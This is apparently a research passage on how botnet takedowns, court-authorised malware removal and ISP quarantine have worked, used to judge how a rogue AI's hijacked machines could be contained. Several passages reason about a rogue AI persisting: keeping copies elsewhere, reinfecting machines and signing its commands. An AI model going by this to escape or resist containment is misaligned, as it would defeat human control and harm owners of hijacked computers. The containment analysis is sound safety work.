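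Sality fell because its operator could not repair it. An ordinary botnet can replace its own software, but Sality infected other programs' files, and a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. The operator once released a version that fixed a serious flaw in how bots downloaded files. That version formed a separate network, and in November 2012 Rossow and colleagues saw nearly ten times as many addresses in the old network as in the new one.

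The weaknesses were publicly known. In 2012, an anonymous writer posted what they claimed was a way to seize the older Sality network and make the infected computers remove the malware, but said that using it would be illegal (iTnews' *DIY satirical Sality takedown posted to Full Disclosure*). Running a removal tool on thousands of strangers' computers could also have damaged some of them. Cutting the machines off from the operator was less risky but took much more work.

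Europol had supported efforts against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls to coordinate in the final weeks before the takedown. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who had worked with Rossow on the 2013 study, called the operation "the most complex botnet takeover we have ever done" (The Next Web, 2026). The takedown came thirteen years after the study, so a published weakness may go unused for years.

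By then, Sality had shrunk to about 15,000 machines. The 2012 sensors recorded about a million addresses a day across both networks. If the ratio of daily addresses to machines online was the same as Torpig's, roughly 270,000 machines were online at once. *Sality 2003* (Kleissner, 2015) reported more than two million infections a day, but may have counted them differently. Old Windows computers probably went out of use faster than infected files reached new ones, and the operator lost far more machines this way than to the takedown.

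Police announced no arrests, and CrowdStrike believes the people behind Sality are in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. The company considers the botnet irrecoverable, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), while The Record notes that the operator might try to build a replacement. Both may be right, since the operator could build a new botnet with new malware and would not need the old network. There seem to be no public reports so far of a response from the operator.

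### Kelihos, TrickBot and Emotet

Other operators did build replacements. Researchers sinkholed Kelihos, a peer-to-peer spam botnet, in September 2011, when it had about 41,000 machines. A second version had more than 100,000 by March 2012, when researchers sinkholed that too. A very similar network appeared less than a day later, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013), and security companies argued over whether the old botnet had survived or the operator had started a new one.

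CrowdStrike sinkholed the third version of Kelihos in February 2013, during a conference talk. That November, Lemos (2013) wrote in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* that the botnet kept coming back. It ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Pyotr Levashov, on holiday in Barcelona, and the FBI and its partners poisoned the botnet's peer lists again. The technical method was much the same as before, so the arrest probably made the difference, although the defenders had also gained practice.

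TrickBot, which stole banking details and later opened the way for ransomware gangs, used ordinary command servers with several backups. In autumn 2020, somebody sent its machines a false configuration file that listed each machine's own address as the command server's. The Washington Post attributed this to US Cyber Command. Microsoft obtained a court order against servers in the United States and worked with hosting companies elsewhere. By 20 October, Microsoft had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including 58 of the 59 that the operators tried to add after the operation began. TrickBot was still spreading in 2021, and its operators retired it early in 2022, after moving to newer malware.

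Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers and disabled the operation "from the inside", according to officials quoted in Gizmodo's *‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’ Botnet Disrupted by Global Police Sting*. Ukrainian police arrested two people thought to maintain the servers. The authorities sent details of the victims to computer emergency teams around the world (Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*), and in April the police removed the malware from the infected computers.

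Emotet still returned in November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of it. The operators could rebuild without their old machines because they had access to TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived its own takedown a year earlier. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 machines in the new Emotet botnet. That was much smaller than the old one, even allowing for the shorter period, as US authorities had estimated that the old botnet infected 1.6 million computers over nearly ten months.

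Srizbi's operators regained many of the machines they had lost, while the operators of Kelihos and Emotet mainly infected new ones. Sinkholing or cleaning up the old machines could not have prevented these new infections.

### Why GameOver Zeus did not recover

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, stole from bank accounts and installed ransomware. US authorities estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. It survived attacks on its peer lists before an operation in June 2014 succeeded. Researchers who took part in that operation told Krebs (2014) that they hadn't known, at the time of the first attack, about a separate layer of proxies through which the bots could still reach the operators. By 2014, they had studied the botnet for two and a half years.

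This time, in one operation, the defenders poisoned the peer lists, took control of the backup domains that the malware generated, and seized servers. A new version without the peer-to-peer network appeared in July. Researchers used sinkholes to count roughly 10,000 infections that summer, and the botnet never came close to its earlier size.

The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, is still free, so an arrest cannot explain why the botnet was not rebuilt. But the United States had named and charged him, and he may have decided that rebuilding it would attract too much attention. Some criminals who had worked with him switched to other banking malware, so the thefts continued.

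Customers of a disrupted malware service can also move to a competitor. Shadowserver's *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* describes how Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords, became one of the leading products of its kind after an international police campaign called Operation Endgame disrupted its competitors. The police then disrupted Rhadamanthys in November 2025. A year later, they seized 235 servers and 257 domains belonging to three more malware services (Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026)).

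### How often botnets return

Twelve of the best-known takedowns had the following results. Sality is missing because it is too early to tell.

| Botnet | Takedown | Method | Arrests | State after six to twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | November 2008 | Hosting company disconnected | None | Recovered within three months, then eliminated by Microsoft's cleanup |
| Mariposa | December 2009 | Domains redirected | Three in Spain | Operators briefly regained control before their arrest; no return since |
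| Rustock | March 2011 | Servers and domains seized | None | No return |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | Peer lists poisoned, domains disabled | None | Larger second version |
| DNSChanger | November 2011 | Servers seized | Six | No return |
| Kelihos | March 2012 | Peer lists poisoned | None | Third version active |
| Kelihos | February 2013 | Peer lists poisoned | None | Active again |
| GameOver Zeus | June 2014 | Peer lists poisoned, domains and servers taken | None | Much smaller successor |
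| Avalanche | November 2016 | Servers seized, domains sinkholed | Five | No return, but 55 per cent of machines still infected |
| Kelihos | April 2017 | Peer lists poisoned | Operator | No return |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Servers disabled | None at the time | Active again |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Servers taken over, malware later removed | Two | Back after ten months |

Half of these takedowns failed to keep the botnet down for a year, counting GameOver Zeus as a success. Botnets returned after five of the seven takedowns without arrests and one of the five with arrests. The one that returned despite arrests was Emotet, where the police caught people who maintained servers but apparently missed the leaders.

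The difference could still be luck. If arrests had no effect, assigning the same six returns to cases at random would leave the arrest group with one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since three of the five returns without an arrest were of Kelihos. Kelihos is better evidence than the totals that arrests help, because the same method failed against it three times and then worked when police also caught the operator.

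Whether a botnet stays down depends less on the takedown method than on whether defenders close every channel its operators could use to control it. Like Rustock, GameOver Zeus stayed down without an arrest after defenders took over its servers and backup domains at the same time.

These famous cases are a biased sample. Police and companies announce the operations they are proud of, and journalists are most interested in large botnets and surprising returns. Many smaller botnets disappear without anybody recording why. Some would have ended anyway, as the Bitcoin-mining botnet Miner did after eight months. The table therefore can't show how often takedowns work overall. The 42 simple botnets that Nadji and colleagues identified suggest that the average botnet is easier to take down than those in the table.

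The takedowns without arrests are the closer comparison for a rogue AI, since police could not detain it. They suggest that an AI could often recover from losing one set of hijacked machines, provided it kept a copy of itself elsewhere and a way to infect new machines. Each rebuilt botnet still had to grow again, and Emotet's operators needed ten months and another gang's machines to start rebuilding.

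## Removing malware from victims' machines by court order

Most takedowns leave the malware in place because removing it means running commands on private computers, and doing that without permission is a crime. Since 2011, US authorities have asked judges for that permission. They began by sending malware commands to stop running, and have since deleted malware and changed settings on infected machines. French and German police have also removed malware remotely.

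### Coreflood

Coreflood stole passwords and bank details from Windows computers for almost ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department moves to disable malicious software* (2011) reports that the network included more than 2 million computers. That figure probably counts every computer infected over the whole period, since the Justice Department described a network of hundreds of thousands.

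On 11 April 2011, federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unknown operators of the Coreflood botnet and won the right to seize 29 domain names (Krebs on Security, 2011). A restraining order also let the government replace the operators' servers with its own and send a stop command to each infected computer that contacted them. The command worked because the malware was old and didn't check who had sent it, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). If an owner restarted the computer, Coreflood started again, contacted the server and received the same command.

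The government chose not to send a delete command. A SecureWorks researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons* said deletion might have crashed some computers. Owners could opt out of the stop command, and the FBI later asked identified victims for written consent before removing the malware remotely.

Within weeks, the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 per cent in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. The department said this was because Coreflood could no longer update itself to evade antivirus software, and because many victims removed it after the FBI and internet providers warned them. But the department measured the botnet by the messages that infected computers sent to the server, and a computer on which Coreflood had been stopped sent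 none until the computer restarted. Part of the fall may therefore reflect the stop command rather than cleanup. The command still gave victims time to remove the malware. For example, one hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers could repair them without also having to stop an ongoing theft of data.

### Rule 41

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants in US federal courts. Previously, magistrate judges could approve searches only in their own district, with limited exceptions (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Proposed Changes to Rule 41*, 2016). The country has 94 federal districts, and a large botnet can have machines in all of them.

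An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 lets one judge approve remote searches outside the judge's district in two situations. The first is when somebody has used technology to hide a computer's location. The second, written for botnets, is when investigators are investigating a violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), the part of federal hacking law that covers damage to computers. In that case, the computers must be "damaged without authorization" and in five or more districts. The damage requirement is easy to meet because the law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, and the FBI argues that installing malware qualifies.

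Officers must also make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, by email if necessary. A judge can let them delay this notice for up to 30 days after the search, or longer if the facts justify it.

The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but it doesn't mention deleting anything. The FBI addressed this gap in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, filed in December 2023 against KV, a botnet of hijacked routers. The FBI argued that officers may seize a hijacked router because it is an instrument of crime. Deleting the malware removes the router from the hackers' control but leaves it with its owner, which is less intrusive than collecting it from the owner's home. The committee that drafted the amendment had also expected investigators to install software remotely on large numbers of victims'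 computers.

This part of the rule assumes a human offender, since § 1030(a)(5) punishes "whoever" knowingly or intentionally commits certain acts. If a rogue AI built a botnet without being asked to, it might be unclear whether anyone had broken that law. Investigators could probably still get a warrant while they looked for whoever had released the AI, but no court seems to have considered the question.

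### Qakbot, step by step

Qakbot infected Windows computers through email, and its operators sold ransomware gangs access to them. The Justice Department's warrant application (2023) describes three layers of servers. The first was made up of infected computers with an extra module that relayed messages. The operators rented the servers in the second and third layers outside the United States and sent their orders from the third.

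The FBI first gained access to the administrators' computers, where it learned how the botnet worked and obtained its encryption keys. It then wrote two programs, a replacement for the relay module and an uninstaller, and tested both to make sure they would not affect other files. On 21 August 2023, a magistrate judge in California approved their use on infected computers in the United States for 14 days, at any hour.

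The operation began on 25 August. The FBI used Qakbot's own commands to make the relay computers install the FBI's replacement module, whose new encryption key locked the operators out. It then made the relays pass all messages to an FBI server. The other infected computers tried to make contact every one to four minutes, and when they reached the FBI server, it sent them a command to download the uninstaller. The server also recorded their addresses so that the FBI and its partners could notify the owners. The government announced the operation on 29 August.

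The widely quoted figure of 700,000 is the total number of computers that the FBI had identified, by address, as having an active infection at some time between September 2022 and mid-June 2023. About 200,000 of them appeared to be in the United States and still infected. On the day of the announcement, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the authorities had removed the malware from tens of thousands of computers.

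The uninstaller did not remove other malware that had arrived through Qakbot, such as ransomware. The authorities announced no arrests, and, as with Emotet, the takedown did not stop the operators from infecting new machines. In December 2023, Microsoft found a new version of Qakbot in a small email campaign aimed at the hospitality industry. In May 2025, US prosecutors charged a Russian, Rustam Gallyamov, with leading the group and alleged that he had continued to attack companies by other means after the takedown.

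### Getting the malware to obey

Authorities have used similar methods against other botnets and, in a few cases, against hacked machines that did not form a botnet.

| Target | Date | What the authorities did | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | April 2011 | Stopped the malware | Hundreds of thousands of computers |
| Retadup | From July 2019 | Made the malware delete itself | 850,000 infections |
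| Emotet | January to April 2021 | Cut computers off, then uninstalled the malware | 1.6 million computers over nearly ten months |
| Exchange web shells | April 2021 | Copied and deleted the hackers' scripts | Hundreds of US servers |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Cut computers off and removed the malware | 700,000 computers over nine and a half months |
| KV | December 2023 | Deleted the malware and temporarily blocked its return | Hundreds of US routers |
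| Raptor Train | September 2024 | Disabled the malware | More than 200,000 devices |
| PlugX | August 2024 to January 2025 | Made the malware delete itself | About 4,258 US computers and networks |
| Routers hijacked by Russian military intelligence | April 2026 | Reset the routers' settings and closed the hackers' way in | Routers in more than 23 US states |
| Gootloader | November 2026 | Removed the malware from servers that spread it | Over 100 servers |

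Most of these operations depended on a command or a flaw in the malware itself. The security company Avast discovered a flaw in Retadup, which mainly mined cryptocurrency on computers in Latin America, that let whoever controlled the command server make the malware destroy itself. Most of the servers were in France, and French police replaced them with one that sent the reply needed to trigger this. PlugX, which Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying, had a built-in self-delete command. After French police gained control of its server, they and the FBI used the command to make PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and remove itself, as Courthouse News reports.

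Without the signing key, investigators can't use this method on malware that accepts only signed commands, as Conficker did. Machines still infected with Sality report to CrowdStrike's servers, according to TechCentral.ie, but their owners have to remove the malware themselves. A rogue AI could also sign its commands, although investigators might find the key on one of its machines, much as the FBI found Qakbot's.

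A botnet's operators can also fight back during a takedown. When the FBI took over Raptor Train, a botnet that a Chinese company ran on routers and cameras, someone flooded the FBI's servers with traffic, but the attack failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. With Retadup, Avast had worried that the operators would notice the plan and send ransomware to every infected computer while they still could.

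### Borders and missing machines

A US warrant covers computers in the United States, which made up less than a third of those the FBI had linked to Qakbot. Computers elsewhere also received the uninstaller in an operation that involved authorities in six European countries. Sekoia, the French company that had found the PlugX command server, helped ten other countries carry out their own removals under a separate legal framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. That is nearly 11 per address, so many of the computers probably shared an address or needed more than one command.

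German police built a replacement for the Emotet malware's update file, and infected computers around the world downloaded it, which shows how far an operation by one country can spread. The file overwrote Emotet's encryption keys and its list of servers, which cut the computers off from the botnet. A later version uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. The delay apparently gave companies time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed. In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, FBI agent Newman (2021) told a US court that foreign police, not the FBI, had put the file on a server overseas. Newman asked for a warrant only in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were acting jointly.

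Even a working command reaches only machines that are switched on and still trying to make contact. In the first three and a half weeks of the Emotet operation, about 2,000 US computers received the file, although investigators had counted more than 45,000 that seemed to be infected. Emotet tried to contact its servers about every fifteen minutes, so a computer in regular use should have received the file quickly. Many of the rest may have been switched off, already clean, or counted more than once because investigators identified computers by IP address. The FBI needed four successive warrants to continue the Emotet operation and nine for PlugX. PlugX also spread through USB sticks, and no command could reach the copies on sticks that were unplugged.

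### Clean but still vulnerable

Removing malware doesn't necessarily repair the weakness that let it in. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left web shells, small scripts that let them send commands to a server over the internet. That April, the FBI deleted hundreds of the web shells using the scripts' passwords, but it did not patch the servers or look for other malware.

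The KV botnet, used by the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon, consisted mainly of old Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates. Restarting a router removed the malware but left the router open to reinfection, so the FBI also blocked its communication with the botnet. But another restart would undo the block, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The hackers tried to reinfect routers within days, apparently with little success. In November 2024, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the botnet with the same types of router.

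The FBI went further in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of TP-Link routers to send some users to fake login pages. According to the Justice Department, the FBI reset those settings and blocked the hackers' original way in, although owners could reverse the changes. The same Russian unit had lost a network of hundreds of routers to an FBI operation in January 2024, but that had not stopped it from hijacking others.

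The company behind Raptor Train also kept working. Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in October the FBI seized seven domains used for the company's other hacking tools, one of which was still in use in March. The case includes no evidence that the company had rebuilt the botnet.

In November 2026, authorities concentrated on the machines that spread Gootloader, malware that enabled ransomware attacks. They removed it from over 100 servers, some of which hosted hacked WordPress sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The authorities relied on internet providers and the Shadowserver Foundation to help notify those victims.

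### Objections and the government's replies

Digital-rights groups opposed the change to Rule 41 before it took effect. One witness told the rules committee, in testimony published by U.S. Courts, that remote searches were invasive and could cause damage. The witness argued that if they were lawful at all, they needed strict limits that a procedural rule could not provide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cited as a warning the FBI's investigation of Playpen, a website for child abuse images, in which a single warrant let agents send malware to over a thousand computers around the world. Botnet cases differ from that one because the computers' owners are victims rather than suspects.

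The Justice Department replied in 2016 that the amendment only changed which judge could hear an application and did not permit any search that was otherwise illegal. Mike Masnick mocked this defence in Techdirt's *DOJ Insists That Rule 41 Change Is Not Important* (2016). The department was right about the wording, but the change made a great practical difference because few investigators would have applied to dozens of courts to clean one botnet.

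The FBI defends searching innocent owners' computers by citing *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allows searches of property whose owner is not a suspect. It also points out that its commands don't collect the contents of people's files, and that it tests the commands first. For KV, it tested the delete command on every Cisco and Netgear model it had found in the botnet. There seem to be no public reports of serious damage from any of these operations. But most of the evidence comes from the agencies that ran them, and an owner whose computer failed might not know why.

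TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* describes court-authorized malware removal as common practice by January 2025. Owners get no chance to object beforehand. The FBI says a warning could reach the hackers, who might change the malware or destroy evidence. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy during the operation, but it also means that judges hear only the government's side. Owners may learn of the search afterwards through their internet provider or a public announcement, if they learn of it at all. They have little reason to sue over the removal of malware, so courts have rarely had to test the claim that deleting it counts as a seizure.

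The practice expanded, as critics had predicted. In 2011, owners could opt out of a command that only stopped Coreflood, but by 2026 the FBI was changing router settings without asking the owners. The operations have still been narrower than the critics feared, because the published warrants limit agents to the malware, the hackers' changes and technical data about the infection. The international precedent is harder to limit. German police changed software on American computers with the FBI's approval, but a less friendly government could claim the right to do the same without seeking approval.

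## Notifying and quarantining infected customers, and how long infections last

Courts have ordered the removal of malware at most a few dozen times, so cleanup usually depends on somebody telling owners that their machines are infected. Sinkholes and honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders leave open to attack, record the internet address of each machine that contacts them and the time of contact. Groups such as the Shadowserver Foundation sort these addresses by network and send each internet provider a daily list. The provider then looks up which customer had each address at the recorded time and contacts them.

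Only the provider can easily do the last step, because only its records connect an address to a name. Even the provider usually can't tell which device is infected, since all the devices in a home normally share one public address.

### A few dozen providers

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) tested whether providers could make much difference to botnets. The researchers used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses had never been published or used, so anything sent there was almost certainly spam. Between 2005 and 2008, machines at 138 million IP addresses connected to it. Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of these IP addresses and 50 providers for more than half, out of somewhere between 4,000 and 100,000 providers worldwide. Adding the next 150 raised the share by only 8 percentage points. Computerworld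 reports that a later version added data from 2009 and still found about half the infected machines at 50 providers.

These figures count addresses, and providers reassign addresses at different rates, which can distort the counts. But van Eeten and colleagues found the same patterns in daily averages, which reassignment affects much less. Most infected appliances are also on the networks of consumer broadband providers. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found 87 per cent of Mirai-infected addresses there.

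Some internet providers had at least 100 times as many infected machines on their networks as others of similar size. Even within the United States or Germany, the difference was at least tenfold. Providers in the same country face the same laws and have similar customers, so much of the difference probably comes from how hard each one tries to deal with infections.

Some internet providers made little effort to notify infected customers. One with over four million customers told van Eeten and Bauer that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Security researchers at the time typically estimated that about 5 per cent of connected machines were infected, which would have meant about 200,000 infections among this provider's customers. Even at 1 per cent there would have been 40,000, and contacting all of those customers at that pace would have taken more than three years, without counting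 new infections.

### A trial of quarantine

As well as warning infected customers, a provider can place them in a walled garden, a connection that stays restricted until they deal with the infection. Çetin and colleagues tested this with a European provider that had several million broadband customers. Its walled garden allowed access to only 41 web domains, including those for antivirus tools, Microsoft updates, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Customers who tried to open any other page saw a notice about the infection.

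Customers could restore their connection immediately by filling in a form about what they had done, though the provider could not check their answers. Those who were quarantined twice more soon afterward lost this option and had to ask the provider's staff to restore their connection. Anyone who did nothing was released from quarantine after 30 days.

From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean after two weeks only if none of the study's three monitoring systems detected an infection during the following 21 days.

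| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine reduced the share of customers still infected from 26 to 8 per cent, while email made no measurable difference. The quarantine group had only 40 people, so the true share still infected after quarantine could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 20 per cent. Clearer instructions may have mattered little, because the provider had quarantined 97 other customers with a more technical notice in the months before the trial, and 12 per cent of them were still infected after two weeks.

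Email probably failed because people overlooked it. Only 8 of the 16 emailed customers who agreed to an interview remembered receiving the message. Nearly everyone in quarantine remembered the notice, though many misunderstood it. About a third said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40 per cent had also disconnected a device, which works even if the owner doesn't understand the malware.

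A surprising number of infections disappeared even though the customers had received no warning. Mirai doesn't survive a restart, so people who switched their devices off removed it by accident. Over a third of infections in the control group vanished within an hour of first appearing. On the same provider's business network, where customers also received no warnings and probably left more devices running, only 58 per cent were clean after two weeks.

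Restarts alone can't explain why the infections didn't return. Çetin and colleagues infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six were reinfected within an hour, one of them in less than two minutes. The seventh, a camera, avoided reinfection because it blocked logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password. Yet of the 97 customers quarantined before the trial, only five were infected again in the next five months.

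Perhaps people left their devices unplugged or reset their routers in a way that shielded them from the internet. That could explain why the quarantined customers stayed clean, but not why most of the control group also did for at least three weeks. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation. The earlier calculation that restarts hardly shrink a Mirai botnet assumed that a restarted device is just as easy to infect as before, which was evidently wrong for many of these homes.

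The 92 per cent figure may not apply to other malware or other providers. For example, a restart wouldn't clean the television boxes whose malware reinstalls itself. Quarantine also reaches only the infections that somebody reports. In their own monitoring, the researchers detected about 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's consumer network, but the Shadowserver list the provider relied on included only about a tenth of them.

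### National schemes

Several governments have tried to get providers to contact more of their customers. In Germany, the internet industry association eco opened an advice centre called Botfrei in 2010, partly with government money. It identified infected computers, asked providers to warn the owners, and offered free removal tools, a forum and a call centre. Botfrei reported falling malware rates in its own evaluations. Many of its visitors came without a warning from their provider, so publicity may have helped as much as the notices.

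Australia's largest internet providers, under pressure from the government, drew up a voluntary code that called for contacting infected customers and filtering their connections. Japan set up the Cyber Clean Center, which a programme called ACTIVE later replaced.

Since 2019, Japan has also looked for vulnerable devices before criminals infect them. In a project called NOTICE, the state research institute NICT tries to log in to devices across the country with weak passwords, and internet providers warn the owners when it succeeds. In 2024 the project also began searching for outdated software and devices already infected. By December 2025, 96 internet providers and 14 other organisations were taking part, according to *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026), a presentation on why security isn't keeping up with the growth of IoT devices.

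NOTICE's clearest successes required little or no action from device owners. After a manufacturer released new software for one product and NOTICE began sending warnings, the number of devices spreading malware fell from an average of 6,000 to 2,000. In another case, an internet provider blocked outside access to routers built into apartment walls, and the number of these routers that NOTICE could detect fell by about 90%.

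Email warnings did as badly as they did in Çetin and colleagues' trial. When NICT studied how people react to a NOTICE warning among other emails, only about half noticed it. Of those who noticed it but didn't find it particularly interesting, most took it for spam or thought it didn't concern them. Providers told NICT that companies responded quickly but households were hard to reach, and that people could do little unless the warning identified the device. Some devices have no fix, so providers can't usefully send a warning about them.

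The number of infections in Japan depends heavily on what criminals are doing, so it doesn't show how well NOTICE works. NICT counted between 730 and 11,500 infected IoT devices a day in 2024, with an average of about 2,600. Counting only Mirai infections would now miss many hijacked devices. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) shows Mirai-like machines falling to about 30 per cent of the Japanese sources that were scanning for a common login service. The rest were devices infected with other malware.

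### Six years of Conficker

Conficker is an example of a botnet whose operators had gone, leaving only the cleanup. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed the worm's sinkhole records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014 in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. They measured infections by the average number of IP addresses seen per hour. The Torpig count showed that machines changing address barely distort this hourly figure.

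In most countries, the number of infected machines rose along an S-shaped curve and peaked around the end of 2010. After that it fell by a roughly constant percentage each week, which is exponential decay:

N(t) = N0 e^(−rt)

Here N0 is the number of infected machines at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and r is the share lost per week. Half the machines are gone when e^(−rt) = 1/2, so the half-life is ln 2 / r. The median country had r = 0.009, so it lost 37 per cent of its infections a year and had a half-life of 77 weeks, or about a year and a half. In the slowest countries r was about 0.005, which gives a half-life of 139 weeks. The fastest countries lost more than half their infections every year.

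The worldwide totals give nearly the same answer. In early 2011 the Conficker Working Group reported more than five million infected computers, and Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million still infected when their data ended about 190 weeks later. Fitting the equation to those two points gives r = 0.0084 and a half-life of 82 weeks, although the two counts may not have used the same method.

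About a year after those data end, more than 700,000 addresses were still routinely contacting Conficker's sinkholes, according to DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record*. If the number kept falling at the median rate, it would be about 4,000 by late 2026, or about 40,000 at the rate of the slowest countries. The real number could be even higher, because the machines that stay infected longest are often ones nobody looks after.

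Asghari and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how quickly infections declined between countries with national schemes and the rest (p = 0.54). Only about half a dozen of the countries had schemes, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, and eco's staff said that much of Germany's response to Conficker took place before Botfrei opened. A large benefit should still have been visible.

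Each country's peak infection level depended more on its computers and their owners. After the researchers allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, unlicensed software and a general index of technological development together explained 78 per cent of the variation between countries. People with pirated copies often switched off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable the software.

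In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable versions. Much of the apparent cleanup may therefore have come from people replacing old computers, and the owners of infected machines seem to have replaced theirs later than average.

### Low priority or a hard problem

Infections last partly because they rarely bother the owner. A camera that sends attack traffic at night still works. Its manufacturer may also have stopped releasing updates years ago. NICT found that fewer than 10 per cent of the devices it could log in to had gone on sale since Japan introduced security standards for new equipment. Newer devices have had less time to reach homes, but older ones will remain in use for years.

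Providers pay for cleanup while other people receive most of the benefit. About half the quarantined customers in Çetin and colleagues' study phoned the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email. A few threatened to cancel their contracts. Noroozian writes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine "works but is costly". Spam gives providers some reason to act, because other networks may refuse mail from a provider with many infected customers, but a dormant infection costs the provider nothing.

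People involved in the German and Dutch schemes told Asghari and colleagues that providers did receive the lists of infected addresses. The providers may have ignored them because defenders had already cut off the Conficker botnet, which may explain why the national schemes had so little effect on it. By contrast, Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010), a summary of research on spam-sending machines, lists government efforts among the things that seemed to reduce infections.

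Ignoring Conficker was a mistake if the infected machines were open to other malware, and many probably were. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 per cent of the IP addresses with GameOver Zeus infections also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. Address changes and shared connections may have inflated that figure, but the overlap was still 6 per cent when the researchers compared the addresses day by day.

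Conficker was hard to remove partly because it switched off Windows updates and blocked security websites. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Yet both providers had relatively few Conficker infections at the peak, and Microsoft's removal tool had within weeks cleaned nearly all the computers infected with Srizbi. The low priority given to cleanup therefore probably explains much of Conficker's long survival. More effort would still not have matched the 92 per cent cleanup rate for Mirai, because Conficker, unlike Mirai, survived restarts.

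A botnet run by a rogue AI would presumably get more attention than a dormant worm. Quarantine would also hurt the AI before anyone removed the malware, because a machine that can reach only 41 approved domains can't receive commands or exchange data with the rest of the botnet. If an AI held a million home computers, half of them served by 50 providers that all had large enough walled gardens, those providers could cut off 500,000 machines within days. At Conficker's median rate of decline, the botnet would lose only about 9,000 in the first week. But the providers would first need the machines' addresses, and with lists as incomplete as the one in the trial, they would find only about 50,000 of the machines on the first day.

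## Mining on hijacked personal computers and browsers

Most of the botnets described so far used their machines' internet connections rather than the processors and memory a rogue AI would need, so their income is a poor guide to the value of stolen computing power. Income from cryptocurrency mining is a better guide, because mining turns processor time directly into money. A miner needs no customers, and each machine exchanges only a few hundred bytes at a time with a server. The coins also trade at public prices, so researchers can often work out what a botnet earned.

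### From processor time to money

A cryptocurrency records payments in batches called blocks. To add a block, a computer has to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the first to solve it receives newly created coins. The computer combines the block's contents with a number of its own choosing and runs them through a hash function, which produces another, seemingly random number called a hash. Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, give the winning condition for the currency Monero:

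hash × difficulty < 2^256

The hash is equally likely to be any number below 2^256, so each guess wins with probability 1/difficulty. Monero adjusts the difficulty to keep wins about two minutes apart however many computers are guessing, so each computer earns less when more join.

In mid-2018 the difficulty was about 55.4 billion. A 2013 laptop that Rüth and colleagues tested made 20 guesses a second in a web browser, so it would have taken an average of 88 years to win one block on its own.

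Small miners therefore join pools. UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin* compares a pool to co-workers who buy lottery tickets together and split the winnings. The pool gives each machine an easier version of the puzzle, which it solves every so often. Each solution is evidence of work that the pool can check with a single hash. When one of the machines solves the real puzzle, the pool divides the coins in proportion to the work each has done. This suits a botnet because even slow machines bring in a steady income, and the operator loses almost nothing when one of them disappears.

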